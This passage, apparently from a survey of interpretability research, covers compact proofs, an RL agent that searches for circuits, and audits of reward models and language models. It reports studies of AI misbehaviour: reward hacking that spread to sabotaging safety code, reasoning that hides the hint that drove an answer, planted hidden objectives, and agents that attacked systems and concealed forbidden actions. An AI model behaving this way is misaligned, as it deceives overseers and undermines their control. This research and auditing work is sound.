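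Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network is a very small transformer, the design behind most language models. It compares the four numbers, gives each a share of its attention, and copies the ones that get the most. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the list 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 gets about $3.4/(3.4+3)$, or 53%, of the attention, slightly more than the three 39s combined.

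The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (almost 17 million) lists. To shorten it, Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the related lists with four. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation of how the network works and use worst-case bounds for whatever the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
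|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of an error like the false alarm in interval arithmetic. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 when a switch is on, and another part subtracts 10 when it is on. The total is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases gives −10, which requires the switch to be off for the first part and on for the second. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the shared effect from one part to the other before taking the worst cases.

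*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how compact proofs can also be used to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a more accurate explanation should give a tighter guarantee and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Kohler and colleagues similarly used computing time and size in bytes to compare readable policies, but neither method shows that a person has understood the explanation or policy.

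Larger networks are difficult because errors build up from layer to layer. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers try to produce the proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error after one layer, $K$ is the most the next layer can magnify it, and $\eta$ is the new error that layer adds, then

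$$\varepsilon_l \le K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta.$$

With $K = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the limit on the error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and about 102 after ten. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof cannot rely on this without an explanation of why they do. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful limits within a single layer of one type but none for the whole model. Separately, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proves how one kind of layer does clock arithmetic, a step that earlier explanations did not cover.

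These proofs would need a lot of work before they could support adopting a policy. They bound the average error over a fixed set of inputs, but a policy's actions change which inputs it receives. Even without that problem, a guarantee of 95.3% correct actions would allow more than nine errors in a 200-step mission. Researchers can more immediately use the proofs to see how much of a network an explanation has missed.

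### Agents that search for circuits

Reinforcement learning can also do some of the searching for circuits. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to find them in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with roughly 32,000 connections between its main parts. One behaviour to explain is that the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John".

A standard method first scores the connections and keeps the top 3,000. At each step, the agent can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut everything that leaves one part, or stop. The program replaces the signal on each cut connection with the signal from a prompt that has a different answer. It then measures faithfulness, which is how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's predictions:

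$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}}$$

KL is a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is its value when every connection is cut. A perfect circuit scores 1. The agent's reward is the change in

$$\Phi = w\left(1-\frac{k}{3000}\right) - \lambda\max(0,\tau-f),$$

where $k$ is the number of connections left and $\tau$ is the target faithfulness. With $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, for example, cutting 300 connections earns 0.1, but ending up 0.02 below the target costs 0.2.

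Khadka trained one policy on 12 versions of three behaviours, then froze it. The frozen policy found faithful circuits for seven new behaviours, and for the six with a published analysis, it recovered most or all of the parts that people had identified. Removing a circuit destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size did not reproduce it. Brief extra training generally improved the results.

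An existing search, ACDC, still finds smaller circuits:

| Behaviour | ACDC: connections kept | ACDC: runs of GPT-2 | MechRL: connections kept | MechRL: runs of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name (used in training) | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 4,155 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 290 | 2,446 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 700 | 2,551 |

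The figures for MechRL leave out about 40,000 runs of extra training for each of the last three behaviours. Training the original policy took another 600,000 runs. Without the extra training, MechRL would have to explain roughly 100 behaviours before its total number of runs was as low as ACDC's, and its circuits would still be larger. Khadka accepts that the policy is not the most efficient method and does not find the smallest circuits, but presents it as evidence that an agent can learn a general way to search.

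MechRL uses one opaque network to study another, but nobody has to trust the agent that proposes a circuit, because anyone can check the circuit by cutting the other connections and running the model. People still have to work out what the circuit does.

### When the policy is a language model

A language model becomes a policy when each word, or piece of a word, counts as an action and the text so far counts as the state. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it to increase a reward. A common objective is to maximise

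$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for moving too far from the starting model. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences. A reviewer can read the delivery vehicle's reward formula and notice what it omits, but a goal defined by a reward model is as opaque as the policy.

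Studies from 2025 suggest that this training often builds on what a model can already do. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten language models before and after training and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues took models that had not learned to reason at length and adjusted their activations at about 12% of words. On mathematics problems, this closed up to 91% of the gap with models that had learned to do so. Training may therefore largely teach a model when to use skills it already has. However, the 91% figure is the best of several results, and some of the reasoning models had learned by imitating another model's answers. The finding also may not hold for the much longer training that developers use now.

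Small changes to the weights can still have wide effects on behaviour. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in other ways, including deliberately sabotaging safety research code in 12% of trials. Good behaviour may generalize less easily. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". CoinRun shows a similar problem on a small scale.

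A model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a model in six environments where a hint revealed which wrong answer would earn the reward. The model learned to use the hint almost every time, but in five of the environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Written reasoning therefore needs to be tested like any other post hoc explanation, by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the answer changes.

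Developers can also use interpretability tools during training. A response thousands of words long may earn a single reward, so it is hard to tell which words deserve the credit. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to help divide up the credit. The autoencoder stays fixed while the language model changes, so its features may describe the model less accurately as training goes on. Training also risks teaching the model to produce activations that score well. An auditor should therefore use a different tool from the one used in training.

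### Reward models and hidden objectives

A reward model outputs a single number, which makes some checks easier than they are for a chatbot. In 2025, Brian Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently. The models also tended to overrate common words, and rewording a question changed the rankings. The search was exhaustive only for one-word answers to a few questions.

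The reward model SARM calculates its score as a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder features, which is similar to reward decomposition. A developer can see which features raised or lowered the score, but still has to find out what each feature responds to.

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can discover an objective deliberately trained into a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including known mistakes such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the weights and training data and found the objective, while the fourth could only talk to the model and failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed,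 because searching the training data also helped.

Later work automated the audits. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the cause of its behaviour in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that only put questions to the models and compared the answers. Researchers had planted the hidden objectives and behaviours in all these models, and an objective that arises by accident during reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise.

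### What replaces trees, proofs and shields

Some methods from earlier sections do not scale to large language models. A readable decision tree would have to choose among tens of thousands of possible next words based on thousands of earlier ones, few of which mean much alone. Distillation can produce a smaller language model, but the smaller model will also be opaque. For a narrow task, developers can have the language model write a short program and deploy the program instead.

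Exact verification fails for two reasons. First, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 words, and the largest network in the 2026 verification competition was far smaller than a modern language model. Second, even with unlimited computing power, nobody could write "gives no harmful advice" as a condition on the outputs. Auditors have to rely on tests, searches for bad behaviour and studies of the activations, none of which can rule out a fault.

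A shield cannot usefully judge single words, since the same word may be harmless in one answer and dangerous in another. It also has no reliable model of what a website or a customer will do next. But developers can restrict what a language agent does with its tools, for example by running it on an isolated computer and requiring a person to approve payments. These limits work whatever the network has learned, as long as the isolation has no flaws, but they don't prevent harm from bad advice that a person chooses to follow.

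The laboratories have changed their research to suit these conditions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues said that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results. Similarly, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

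Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly.

Researchers are still improving interpretability tools. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one that estimates which concepts a model is using at each layer, based on how small changes in its activations affect its output. Averaging over many positions in a text adds a lot of noise, so they group similar activations and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The new version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the result as preliminary.

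The other reason is that language agents have already caused incidents, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey says investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers who explain agents have long asked why an agent did something at a particular step, and their experiments are well suited to these investigations. If the developer has saved the text and the state of the agent's tools, an investigator can restart the agent just before the incident, remove the suspected cause and run it a hundred times.
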